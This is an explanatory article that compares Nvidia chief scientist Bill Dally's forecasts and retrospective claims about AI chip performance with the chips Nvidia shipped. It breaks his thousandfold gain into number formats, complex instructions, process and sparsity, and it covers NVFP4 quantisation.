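# Bill Dally's forecasts of AI chip performance, compared with the chips that shipped

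## Who is Bill Dally, and what has he claimed about chip performance?

William "Bill" Dally, a computer scientist, has been chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for artificial intelligence, since January 2009. At Hot Chips 2023, an annual gathering of chip and systems engineers, he made the much-repeated claim that a single Nvidia chip's speed at running AI models had risen a thousandfold in ten years. That claim describes chips already on sale, but Dally has also forecast future chip performance, starting in his first year at the company.

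Dally came to Nvidia as an authority on parallel computing, which splits one problem among many processors that work at once. At the California Institute of Technology, he introduced wormhole routing, a way of passing messages between processors that became foundational to high-performance computers, according to Applied Materials' recent biography, *Bill Dally*. He was at MIT from 1986 to 1997, where his team built two experimental parallel computers, the J-Machine and the M-Machine, according to Stanford HAI's *Bill Dally*. He then spent twelve years at Stanford, where he chaired the computer science department. When Nvidia announced his appointment, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's designs had been greatly influenced by Dally's Stanford work on stream processors, which push long runs of data through the same few operations. Dally won the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering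 in 2025.

Dally also has a commercial interest in his claims. He runs Nvidia Research, a group of more than 300 people whose job, according to Nvidia's *Bill Dally*, is to develop technologies that drive the company's "future growth and success". Customers who expect next year's Nvidia chip to be much faster have a reason to stay with Nvidia. Dally also knows things that outsiders don't. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, he declined to discuss some planned advances because they would appear in upcoming chips (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). His forecasts are therefore partly plans, and when he reviews past performance, he chooses what to count.

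### The hardware terms

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia originally built its GPUs to draw images. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions that can also run in parallel, and GPUs are now the main kind of AI accelerator. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in a PC or server, has far fewer, larger cores, each good at running one sequence of instructions quickly. Most of Dally's figures are for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers.

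Chip makers quote speed in operations per second. One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second, one PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS, and one TOPS is a trillion operations per second on any type of number. Dally's charts start with Kepler, the 2012 chip generation, which he puts at about four TFLOPS.

A number like this is usually peak performance, the most operations per second a chip could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real programs fall short of it, sometimes far short. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. During this phase, Dally told his Singapore audience, the memories are busy all the time and the arithmetic units are idle. Better software can also make a chip faster without changing its hardware or its peak. In the same lecture,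 Dally recalled that six months of tuning made Nvidia's H100 chip between two and a half and three times as fast on an industry benchmark.

Peak figures also depend on the number format, which is how the chip stores a number in bits. FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point number, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are shorter floating-point numbers, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer. Shorter numbers are less precise but take much less work to process. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits, as in long multiplication by hand, so Dally estimates that a 16-bit operation takes a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit one.

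A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a nominal size such as 28 nm or 5 nm. The names are poor guides to actual dimensions, and Dally calls them "a little bit made up". From 28 nm to 4 nm, the label shrank sevenfold, while the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks is the dimension that matters, shrank a little less than threefold.

Performance per watt is operations per second divided by electrical power, which equals operations per joule because a watt is one joule per second. If a designer cannot supply more power to a chip or remove more heat from it, the only way to make it faster is to use less energy per operation. Dally has argued this since at least 2010.

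### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the 2010 column

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and he afterwards revised the rate to a doubling every two years. Other people, including Dally, have used a doubling time of 18 months.

What turned more transistors into more speed was Dennard scaling, after a 1974 paper that the IBM scientist Robert Dennard co-wrote. Suppose a new generation of manufacturing shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old length. Its area falls to about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Its capacitance, the charge it must move for each volt, falls to 0.7, the operating voltage can fall to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times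 frequency:

0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48

Each transistor thus draws half the power in half the area, so the power per unit of chip area (power density) stays constant. A chip maker could fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster using the same total power.

This stopped working between about 2005 and 2007. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the dimensions. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1. Each transistor draws as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, although transistor counts kept rising.

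Dally made this case to the general public in a Forbes.com column on 29 April 2010. InsideHPC's *Bill Dally on Moore's Law* reprints the core of it. He wrote that Moore's prediction about transistor counts had laid the groundwork for a second prediction, that CPU performance would double every 18 months. The second prediction depended on each unit of computing using less and less energy. He argued that this "power scaling" had ended, largely unnoticed, and that CPU scaling had ended with it. Doubling the transistors in a serial processor now gave a modest gain in speed "at a tremendous expense in energy".

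His remedy was parallel machines built from many cores, each designed for efficiency. He illustrated the idea with counting the words in his own column. One person can count them all, or each paragraph can go to a different person and someone adds up the totals. He likened joining two to twelve conventional CPU cores on one chip, as Intel and AMD were doing, to making an aeroplane by putting wings on a train. He argued that this would not be enough, because each of those cores uses too much energy per instruction.

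Dally also forecast in the column that every three years the number of transistors, and of cores, could grow fourfold, and that by running each core slightly slower "we can more than triple performance at the same total power" (quoted in Burt, 2010, *Nvidia Exec*). Four times the cores at three-quarters of the speed give three times the performance, and if total power stays the same, the energy per operation has to fall to a third. Tripling in three years means growing 1.44 times a year (calculation: 3^(1/3)). Dally's assumed fourfold rise in transistors every three years matches the fast version of Moore's law, in which the number doubles every 18 months.

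HotHardware's *NVIDIA VP Declares CPU Scaling, Moore's Law, Dead* called the argument little more than a straw man, since Moore had written about how many transistors a maker could build at minimal cost, not about CPU performance. That definition is correct, but Dally had separated the two predictions himself, so the objection weakens his slogan more than his reasoning. InsideHPC's writer agreed with the reasoning but teased him for plugging GPUs. Dally did have a commercial interest in the argument. Nvidia had introduced its Fermi GPU design six months earlier and, as Burt pointed out, was in a legal fight with Intel, the biggest maker of the CPUs that Dally was dismissing.

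He has kept to this view of manufacturing. In the Singapore lecture, he spoke of "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself" and said that more of the gains now come from architecture, the way engineers organise the chip (NUS, 2026).

### Huang's law and its several rates

At Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference in 2018, Huang said that the company's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecular dynamics, the motion of atoms and molecules, 25-fold in five years. He said Moore's law gave tenfold in the same time. The 25-fold figure was not about AI. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the passage, in which Huang spoke of "a supercharged law" but did not name it after himself.

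The name "Huang's Law" came from a journalist, Perry (2018), writing in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* summarized Huang's argument that it was time to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory technology and algorithms as well as in circuits. Nvidia took up the theme in a brochure, *Supercharged Computing for the Da Vincis and Einsteins of Our Time*, under the heading "A supercharged law".

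Christopher Mims brought the name "Huang's Law" to a wider public in a Wall Street Journal column of September 2020, most of which Climateer Investing's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* (2020) reprints. The column gives two quite different rates. Mims defined the law loosely, saying that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years" through hardware and software together. He then cited a figure from Dally that the performance of Nvidia's chips had risen 317 times "for an important class of AI calculations" between November 2012 and May 2020, which Mims correctly described as more than doubling every year. He also found customers who were counting on the faster rate. The head of a company making checkout-free shop systems told him that the company could do nothing and let Nvidia lower its costs each year. TuSimple, which had to run a truck's self-driving system on no more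 than 5 kilowatts, reported that performance was doubling annually.

Nvidia settled on a round number for Huang's law, a doubling every year. Dally gave a keynote at the company's Chinese conference in 2020, and Merritt's article about it, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, described the law as the prediction that GPUs "will double AI performance every year".

The table compares these versions with Moore's law and Dally's 2010 forecast on a single scale. The last two columns are calculated from the stated figures.

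| Version | Growth as stated | Growth per year | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (transistor count) | 2x in two years | 1.41x | 32x |
| Dally's forecast, 2010 | more than 3x in three years | above 1.44x | above 39x |
| Huang's keynote, 2018 | 25x in five years | 1.90x | 625x |
| Mims's definition, 2020 | more than 2x in two years | above 1.41x | above 32x |
| Dally's figure in Mims's column, 2020 | 317x in 7.5 years | 2.16x | about 2,200x |
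| Nvidia's version, 2020 | 2x in one year | 2.00x | 1,024x |

Chips could satisfy Mims's definition of Huang's law by improving only slightly faster than the two-year form of Moore's law. GPUs that improved at exactly the pace Dally forecast in 2010 would have met that definition, but after ten years they would have been 26 times slower than Nvidia's version of the law requires. Claims that the law has held or failed are therefore ambiguous unless they include the definition used.

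The versions also measure different things. Huang's 25-fold gain was in the speed of scientific simulations, while Dally's multiples are for AI inference on a single GPU. Huang had a still larger number in 2018: training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had gone from six days on two GPUs to 18 minutes on a new Nvidia server, a speed-up of about 500. That server held 16 GPUs. (Calculation: six days is 480 times 18 minutes, and with eight times as many chips the gain per chip is about 60.)

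The annual rate of improvement depends on the years counted. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's article on the Hot Chips talk, Merritt spreads the thousandfold gain over a decade, which is almost exactly a doubling each year. The Chip Letter counts eleven years, from 2012 to 2023, and gets a little over 1.8 times a year.

### Forecasts and retrospectives

These are some of Dally's main statements in date order. The 2009 remark is from an interview excerpted in *Stanford's Bill Dally Heads to NVIDIA* (2009).

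- 2009, forecast: the PC of the future will be "a heterogeneous machine", with no figure attached.
- 2010, forecast: GPUs can more than triple their performance every three years at the same power.
- 2020, retrospective: Nvidia's chips became 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020.
- 2020, forecast: Huang's law, in the form of a yearly doubling, will continue "for the foreseeable future".
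- 2023, retrospective: a single GPU's inference performance rose 1,000-fold in ten years.
- 2023, forecast: Huang's law will continue although Moore's law is yielding less.
- 2026, retrospective: a single GPU's performance rose 5,000-fold in 12 years.
- 2026, forecast: there is "still room for a bunch of doublings", which he spoke of per GPU generation and not per year.

The two kinds of statement are easy to confuse because both can be plotted on the same rising line. For example, Merritt's article on the 2020 keynote calls Huang's law a prediction, but its chart shows inference gains Nvidia had already made. Dally needed only two existing chips to arrive at 317. Any two chips of different speeds yield a growth rate, and he could choose the starting chip, workload and number format after seeing the results. A curve fitted to past chips in this way can be accurate without anyone having risked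 a wrong forecast.

The multiples of 317, 1,000 and 5,000 all start from the Kepler generation of 2012, so each later one includes most of the gain in the one before, and they don't count as three separate confirmations. Only chips released after May 2020 can be used to test what Dally forecast that year, and a test of his 2010 column has to start with the GPUs Nvidia was selling in spring 2010.

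## Where did the thousandfold gain come from, by Dally's account?

Dally's multiples of 317, 1,000 and 5,000 come from one chart, which he has extended as Nvidia brought out new chips. An earlier version, in slides posted by the computing society ACM, stops at the A100, whose 1,248 TOPS is about 317 times the 3.94 TOPS of the 2012 K20X. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), presented at Hot Chips, adds the H100 at 4,000 TOPS and changes the chart's title to "1000X in 10 years".

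The table gives the chart's values, the process nodes Dally named in his Singapore lecture, and each chip's calculated gain over the previous one.

| Chip | Generation | Process | TOPS | Gain over previous chip | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | Kepler | 28 nm | 3.94 | – | starting point: FP32, one multiply-add per instruction |
| M40 | Maxwell | 28 nm | 6.84 | 1.7x | none; still FP32 |
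| P100 | Pascal | 16 nm | 21.2 | 3.1x | FP16 and a dot-product instruction |
| V100 | Volta | 16 nm | 125 | 5.9x | tensor cores for FP16 |
| Q8000 | Turing | 16 nm | 261 | 2.1x | tensor cores for INT8 |
| A100 | Ampere | 7 nm | 1,248 | 4.8x | structured sparsity |
| H100 | Hopper | 5 nm | 4,000 | 3.2x | FP8 |

From the first row to the last, the gain is 4,000 / 3.94 = 1,015. Dally splits it among four causes:

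number formats 16 × complex instructions 12.5 × process 2.5 × sparsity 2 = 1,000

These are rounded estimates. Six days before Hot Chips, Dally showed the same chart at a summit of DARPA, the US military's research agency. His slides for that talk, *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (2023), list number formats, complex instructions and manufacturing process as the sources of the gain, without giving a figure for each. At Hot Chips he added that AI models had also become more efficient, which he counts in addition to the thousandfold gain.

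Because a chip's power is limited, much of the argument is about energy per operation.

### Number formats: 16x

Dally uses his square rule for multiplication to credit each halving of the number of bits with a fourfold gain. Going from 32 bits to 8 takes two halvings, for a gain of 4 × 4 = 16.

His slides include energy estimates that Mark Horowitz, a Stanford colleague, published in 2014 for a 45 nm process. The estimates are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

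| Operation | 8-bit integer | 32-bit integer | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Add | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The integer multiplications fit the rule well, with a ratio of 15.5 between 32 and 8 bits. The floating-point multiplications fall a little short, with a ratio of 3.4 for one halving. Halving the bits saves less energy in additions. It also saves less in moving data, because that energy is proportional to the number of bits. Data movement matters because reading a 32-bit number from even a small memory on the chip takes 5 pJ, more than multiplying it. The fourfold figure is therefore fair for the multiplier circuit but overstates the saving in everything around it.

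Researchers found that neural networks could be just as accurate with shorter, less precise numbers in many calculations, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on the talk, reposted by StatNano (2023). Nvidia's GPUs used FP32 for a network's weights until the P100 introduced FP16. The H100 can do certain parts of a large language model in FP8, using two versions of the format, one slightly more precise and the other with slightly more range.

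### Complex instructions: 12.5x

Before a GPU can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally puts the energy for these steps at 30 pJ, again for a 45 nm process. That is twenty times the 1.5 pJ it takes to multiply two FP16 numbers and add the result to a third.

Nvidia responded by making each instruction do more arithmetic. The dot-product instruction does four multiplications and four additions. The V100's matrix instruction, HMMA (half-precision matrix multiply-accumulate), multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the product to a third. Each of the 16 numbers in the result needs four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction does 128 operations. Dally told his Singapore audience that the marketing people disliked the name "MMA instruction" and called the feature tensor cores.

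The table shows the effect. The arithmetic energies and the stated overheads are Dally's, and the other energy figures and the last column are calculated.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, pJ | Arithmetic plus 30 pJ | pJ per operation | Overhead as stated | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add (HFMA) | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 2,000% | 95% |
| Dot product (HDP4A) | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 | 500% | 83% |
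| Matrix (HMMA) | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 | 22% | 21% |

The energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the first row to the last, close to Dally's 12.5. Both rows multiply FP16 numbers, so little of this comes from the number format. The arithmetic itself uses slightly more energy per operation in the last row (0.86 pJ) than in the first (0.75 pJ), so nearly all of the reduction comes from spreading the 30 pJ over more operations.

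Dally's percentages use two different denominators. In the first two rows he divides the overhead by the arithmetic energy alone (30/1.5 and 30/6). For HMMA he divides it by the total (about 30/140). He does the same for IMMA, the integer version, which spends 160 pJ on arithmetic and has a stated overhead of 16% (30/190). The report that StatNano reposted describes this 16% as a share of the arithmetic energy, but that share would be 19%. Because the denominators differ, comparing 2,000% with 16% overstates the improvement. As a share of total energy, overhead fell from 95% to 16%. Dally said in Singapore that it is about 11% in the GPUs Nvidia now ships.

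### Sparsity: 2x

In 2015, Dally and Song Han published a paper showing that most of the connections in a neural network could be removed without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to turn this into speed. This was difficult because the removed connections left zeros in irregular places, while hardware works best when numbers arrive in a regular order.

Nvidia responded by forcing the zeros into a pattern known as 2:4 sparsity. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Engineers first train the network in the ordinary way. In every group of four weights, they then set the two closest to zero to exactly zero. They repeat the whole training with those zeros held in place, so that the remaining weights can make up for the ones removed. Software stores only the two remaining weights in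 each group, with a 2-bit label giving the position of each.

Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6, and the inputs they multiply are 2, 3, 1 and 4. The full sum is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 − 2.4 = −0.85. Pruning removes the middle two weights, and the chip uses the position labels to pick out the matching inputs, 2 and 4. It does two multiplications instead of four and gets 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. Retraining adjusts the remaining weights so that the network as a whole still gives good answers. With 16-bit weights, the group takes up 36 bits, including the position labels, instead of 64.

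The chip gets this speed-up only when the matrices are already pruned. The A100's INT8 peak is 624 TOPS with ordinary matrices and 1,248 with pruned ones, and Dally's chart uses the higher figure. The H100's figure of 4,000 also assumes pruning; without it, the chip's FP8 peak is about 2,000. When Mishra and colleagues timed matrix multiplications on the A100, the speed-up came close to twofold only for large matrices.

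### Process: 2.5x

Between the K20X and the H100, the nominal size of the manufacturing process fell from 28 nm to 5 nm, a factor of 5.6. Dally credits process with only a 2.5x gain because he measures its contribution by performance per watt.

The end of Dennard scaling helps explain the small figure. With voltage nearly fixed, the energy to switch a transistor falls only as fast as its capacitance, which shrinks roughly in proportion to its dimensions. Wire spacing shrank a little less than threefold, so a gain of 2.5 to 3 times is about what one would expect. A newer process also fits more transistors on a chip, but they are of limited use if the chip has already reached its power limit.

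### The update to 5,000x

In November 2024, Dally added the Blackwell generation's B200 chip in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, slides for a US National Academies workshop on data-centre electricity (Dally, 2024). He put the chip at 20,000 TOPS, 5,076 times the K20X's figure, and titled the chart "5000x in 12 years". He also gave a 1,250x gain in efficiency, which implies that the B200 draws four times as much power as the K20X.

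| Factor | August 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product (calculated) | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The new factor of two comes from size. A B200 consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, joined so that programs use them as a single GPU. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of this in Singapore. FP4 doubled the gain from number formats, and the gain from process rose from 2.5 to 3 times. Complex instructions and sparsity contributed nothing further.

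Dally repeated this account in Singapore in May 2026. The *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* transcript gives the same total and factors as his slides, but several details differ. It lists the Maxwell generation at "about six petaflops", while the slides list 6.84 teraflops. It also places FP16 in Maxwell, one generation earlier than IEEE Spectrum does. The transcript gives Blackwell's memory bandwidth as 10 terabytes per second, while the slides give 8 for memory and 10 for the link between the two dies.

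One of the slips affects the arithmetic. According to the transcript, Dally credited the step from 8 bits to 4 with "almost 4x", the same gain as for the earlier halvings. That would bring the number-format factor close to 64. His figure of 32 requires a doubling at that step, which the slides show, from 10 PFLOPS in FP8 to 20 in FP4.

### How NVFP4 gets by with four bits

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In Nvidia's FP4, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. *Four Over Six* (2025), a paper on improving the format, points out that the steps between values are uneven, at 0.5 up to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6. A network's weights have to be scaled to fit this range and then rounded to the nearest value.

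NVFP4 gives every 16 numbers a scale factor of their own, stored in FP8. A block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds that each tensor, the full array of numbers, also has one FP32 scale to bring the block scales within FP8's range. To store a block, the usual method is:

scale = (largest magnitude in the block) / 6, rounded to FP8

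stored value = (original number) / scale, rounded to FP4

The chip multiplies the stored value by the scale to recover an approximation of the original.

Dally calls the use of small blocks vector scaling. He helped develop it with Dai, Venkatesan and colleagues in *VS-Quant* (2021). ResNet50, an image-recognition network, classified 76.2% of images correctly at full precision. With 4-bit integers and no retraining, it scored 75.3% with a separate scale for each small block, against 70.8% with the best coarser scaling. With 3-bit integers, the scores were 69.8% and 8.0%. A small block is less likely to contain an extreme value, and when one does, only the numbers in that block lose precision.

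Dally's other technique is optimal clipping, which means choosing a range that leaves out the most extreme values. Sakr, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Clipping and Magnitude-aware Differentiation for Improved Quantization-aware Training*, with Dally among the authors, derived the best cut-off for evenly spaced levels. For B bits and a cut-off s, the average squared error is

J(s) = (4^−B / 3) · s² · P(|x| ≤ s) + ∫ₛ^∞ (x − s)² f(x) dx

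where P(|x| ≤ s) is the share of numbers within the cut-off and f is the distribution of their magnitudes. The first term is rounding error, which grows with s because the same number of levels has to cover a wider range. It also quadruples with every bit removed. The second term is the error from cutting larger numbers down to s. Lowering s reduces the first and increases the second, and the best s is where any further cut would add more error than it removes. Sakr and colleagues gave a formula that finds it in a few repeated steps, fast enough to use during training.

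A made-up block of 16 numbers illustrates both techniques. It contains 6.75 once, and 4, 3 and 1.5 five times each. Dividing the largest value by 6 gives a scale of 1.125, while clipping at 6 gives a scale of 1.

| Original | Count | Recovered, scale 1.125 | Recovered, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75 | 1 | 6.75 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.375 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1.6875 | 1.5 |
| Total squared error | | 2.13 | 0.56 |

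Clipping introduces an error in the largest number but makes the other fifteen exact, which cuts the total error by about three-quarters. If the whole layer shared one scale and contained a 60 elsewhere, the scale would be 10. The values 6.75, 4 and 3 would then all be rounded to 5, and 1.5 would be rounded to 0. Giving the block its own scale prevents this.

In Singapore, Dally said that optimal clipping makes four bits almost as good as six and is what makes NVFP4 work. That overstates clipping's role in NVFP4 as people generally use it, because the standard method fits the scale to the largest value in the block and doesn't search for the best cut-off. Gupta, Prairie and colleagues (2026), in *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!*, found this practice in widely used software and showed that trying nearby scales instead reduced NVFP4's error by 27%. Some of the better scales are larger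 than the standard one, so not all of that improvement comes from clipping. Vector scaling, by contrast, is part of the format itself.

Nvidia's results suggest that the format still works well. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports an accuracy loss of 1% or less compared with FP8 on the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528. In the pretraining study, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in NVFP4. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a version trained in FP8. Linear layers do most of the model's matrix multiplication, and the engineers kept about 16% of them in a 16-bit format because training broke down when they put all of them in FP4.

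## How much of the thousandfold gain is like for like?

According to Nvidia's data sheets, about half of the thousandfold gain remains if the H100 runs an ordinary, unpruned network, and about a quarter remains if the network also uses 16-bit numbers. In FP32, the format of the chart's starting point, the H100 is only 17 times as fast as the K20X. These are all peak figures, and the gain is different when a chip generates text for one user.

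### Format and sparsity

In both versions of the chart, Dally labels the vertical axis "Int 8 TOPS", but only three of the eight points (the Q8000, A100 and H100) are INT8 speeds. The earlier points are in FP32 or FP16, and the B200 point that Dally added in 2024 is in FP4.

The table compares five of the chips on common scales. Speeds are peak TFLOPS or TOPS without sparsity, and the last two columns are calculated. Deep learning on the K20X ran in FP32, so the chip's FP32 speed is also the baseline for the 16-bit and 8-bit rows.

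| | K20X | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.95 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 | 17x | 19x |
| FP16 | – | 125 | 312 | 990 | 2,250 | 251x | 570x |
| 8-bit | – | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 501x | 1,139x |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 250 | 900 | 1,555 | 3,350 | 7,750 | 13x | 31x |
| Power, watts | 235 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 3.0x | 4.3x |
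| Transistors, billions | 7.1 | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 11x | 29x |

The K20X's speed and bandwidth come from a data sheet by NVIDIA (2013), its power from NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (2013) and its transistor count from NVIDIA's Kepler white paper. NVIDIA's description of the Ampere design (2020) compares the V100 with the A100, and the V100 figures match an older NVIDIA data sheet (2019). The H100 column uses NVIDIA's product page, with the sparse speeds halved. The B200 column is one-eighth of the totals in NVIDIA's data sheet for the HGX B200, an eight-chip board, again with the sparse speeds halved. The last two transistor counts come from Tirumala and Wong's Hot Chips talk, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (2024). NVIDIA's web page for the HGX boards labels the B200's 8-bit total as dense, but the data sheet marks the same number as sparse. The data sheet is probably right, because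 SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* also puts the chip's dense FP8 peak at 4,500.

The FP32 row is the strictest comparison, but it is somewhat unfair to Nvidia because it leaves out tensor cores, to which the company has devoted much of each new chip since 2017. The A100 and its successors can process FP32 inputs on their tensor cores in a mode called TF32, which keeps FP32's range but cuts its precision to that of FP16. The H100's dense TF32 peak is about 495 TFLOPS, or 125 times the K20X's FP32 speed, and programmers can use TF32 without changing their code.

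The V100 is a better starting point because it was the first chip with tensor cores, so FP16 refers to the same kind of operation on it and on later chips. Dense FP16 speed rose 18-fold from the V100 in 2017 to the B200 in 2024, or 1.51 times a year, which is not much above the 1.41 implied by a Moore's law doubling every two years. Speed per die rose ninefold, or 1.37 times a year. Most of the gap between these rates and a yearly doubling comes from features that a designer can add only once, such as tensor cores or the move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

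A poorly matched baseline can exaggerate the gain even when both figures are for the same number format. NVIDIA (2020) advertised the A100 as 20 times faster than the V100 in INT8. The V100's tensor cores could not process INT8, so it was slower in that format (62 TOPS) than in FP16 (125 TFLOPS). In dense FP16, which both chips' tensor cores support, the A100 was 2.5 times as fast. Comparing only INT8 figures would also give odd results for the newest chips, because Nvidia cut INT8 throughput on the B300, the B200's successor, to about 375 TOPS per chip, below the A100's.

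The 2024 update also needs adjusting. Dally's 20,000 TOPS is the sparse FP4 peak of one B200 in the GB200, a two-GPU module that NVIDIA lists at 40 PFLOPS. On the HGX board, the same chip reaches 18,000 TOPS with sparsity and 9,000 without, and the lower figure is 2,278 times the K20X. In Singapore, Dally himself adjusted for the B200's two dies, saying the 5,000-fold gain was "really 2,500" (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* transcript).

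### Power

The H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X and the B200 more than four times. Dividing each gain by the growth in power gives the gain in performance per watt:

| Peak compared with the K20X in FP32 | H100, per watt | B200, per watt |
|---|---|---|
| As on Dally's chart (sparse; FP8 for H100, FP4 for B200) | 336x | 1,071x |
| Dense FP4 | – | 535x |
| Dense 8-bit | 168x | 268x |
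| Dense FP16 | 84x | 134x |
| FP32 | 5.7x | 4.5x |

Dally puts the B200's gain at 5,000x in performance and 1,250x in efficiency. His efficiency figure is close to the 1,071x in the table, and the higher FP4 speed of the GB200 version accounts for part of the difference. He has therefore been open about power. Readers need the efficiency figure as well as the performance figure because electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run.

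His efficiency figure for the H100 is harder to reconcile with his other numbers. The 2023 slides list 9 TOPS per watt, but the 4,000 TOPS and 700 watts on the same slide work out to 5.7. Whole systems are also less efficient than their chips, because processors, switches and fans use power too. Dally lists a server with eight H100s at 32 PFLOPS and 11.3 kilowatts, which is 2.8 TOPS per watt.

Efficiency has improved slowly when the number format is held fixed. Dense FP16 operations per joule rose 5.4-fold from the V100 to the B200, or about 27% a year. The B200 is less efficient than the H100 in FP32.

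### Dividing up the credit

Dally credits number formats with a factor of 16 because he counts a fourfold gain each time the number of bits halves. On Nvidia's chips, peak speed has usually only doubled at such a step. The P100's peak was 10.6 TFLOPS in FP32 and 21.2 in FP16. An Nvidia slide lists the A100's peak as 312 TFLOPS in FP16, 624 TOPS in INT8 and 1,248 TOPS in INT4. Tirumala and Wong report that on the H100, each streaming multiprocessor, the repeated building block of a GPU, performs 2,048 multiply-adds per clock cycle in FP16 and 4,096 in FP8. On the B200, it performs 4,096 in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. Two exceptions are the A100's ordinary units, which are four times as fast in FP16 (78 TFLOPS) as in FP32 (19.5), and the B300, whose dense peak triples from FP8 to FP4.

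If each halving of number length counts as a twofold gain, number formats contributed a factor of 4 to the thousandfold gain, and the factor for complex instructions has to rise from 12.5 to 50 to keep the total. The chips' speeds don't show how much of the gain belongs to each factor. The A100 is 16 times as fast in FP16 on its tensor cores as in FP32 on its ordinary units. Switching from FP32 to TF32 makes it eight times as fast, and going from TF32 to FP16 doubles the speed again. But TF32 multiplies shorter numbers than FP32 does, so part of the eightfold gain also comes from number format.

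The accounting has a second problem. Dally derives his factors for formats, instructions and process from energy per operation, so multiplying them by the factor for sparsity should give the gain in performance per watt, which was 336-fold for the H100. The product is instead 1,000, the gain in total speed, which leaves none of that gain to attribute to the tripling of power. The 2024 list has the same problem. Without the factor for die size, its product is 2,400, about twice the 1,250-fold efficiency gain that Dally reports.

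The fourfold rule is the likeliest culprit. Keeping his other three factors and solving for the format factor gives 336 / (12.5 × 2.5 × 2) = 5.4, or about 2.3 for each of the two halvings. Dally's slides contain a reason to expect a number of this size. In an experimental accelerator that Nvidia Research designed, arithmetic took 47% of the energy, and most of the rest went on moving data in and out of small memories. If halving the bits cuts the arithmetic energy to a quarter and everything else to a half, the total falls to

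0.47 / 4 + 0.53 / 2 = 0.38

which is a gain of 2.6. Vivienne Sze of MIT, who spoke on the same panel as Dally in 2024, went further and said that data movement uses much more energy than computing does, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). If she is right, the gain per halving is closer to two.

### Does Huang's law rest on Moore's law?

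Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, wrote in ExtremeTech in 2020 that Huang's law does not exist. He called it an illusion that depends on the improvements Moore's law makes possible, and thought it was too early to declare a law. Dally said nearly the opposite at the 2024 workshop, attributing the gains to number representation and not to smaller transistors. He credits process improvements with a factor of only 2.5 or 3.

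The low figure comes from measuring process by performance per watt, which leaves out the extra transistors that fit on a chip at a smaller node. The V100 and the H100 are nearly the same size, at 815 and 814 square millimetres, but the H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors and 7.9 times the dense FP16 speed. Speed per transistor about doubled, and the rest of the gain corresponds to the increase in transistors. Hruska's argument is the stronger one for the period since 2017, with the number format held fixed.

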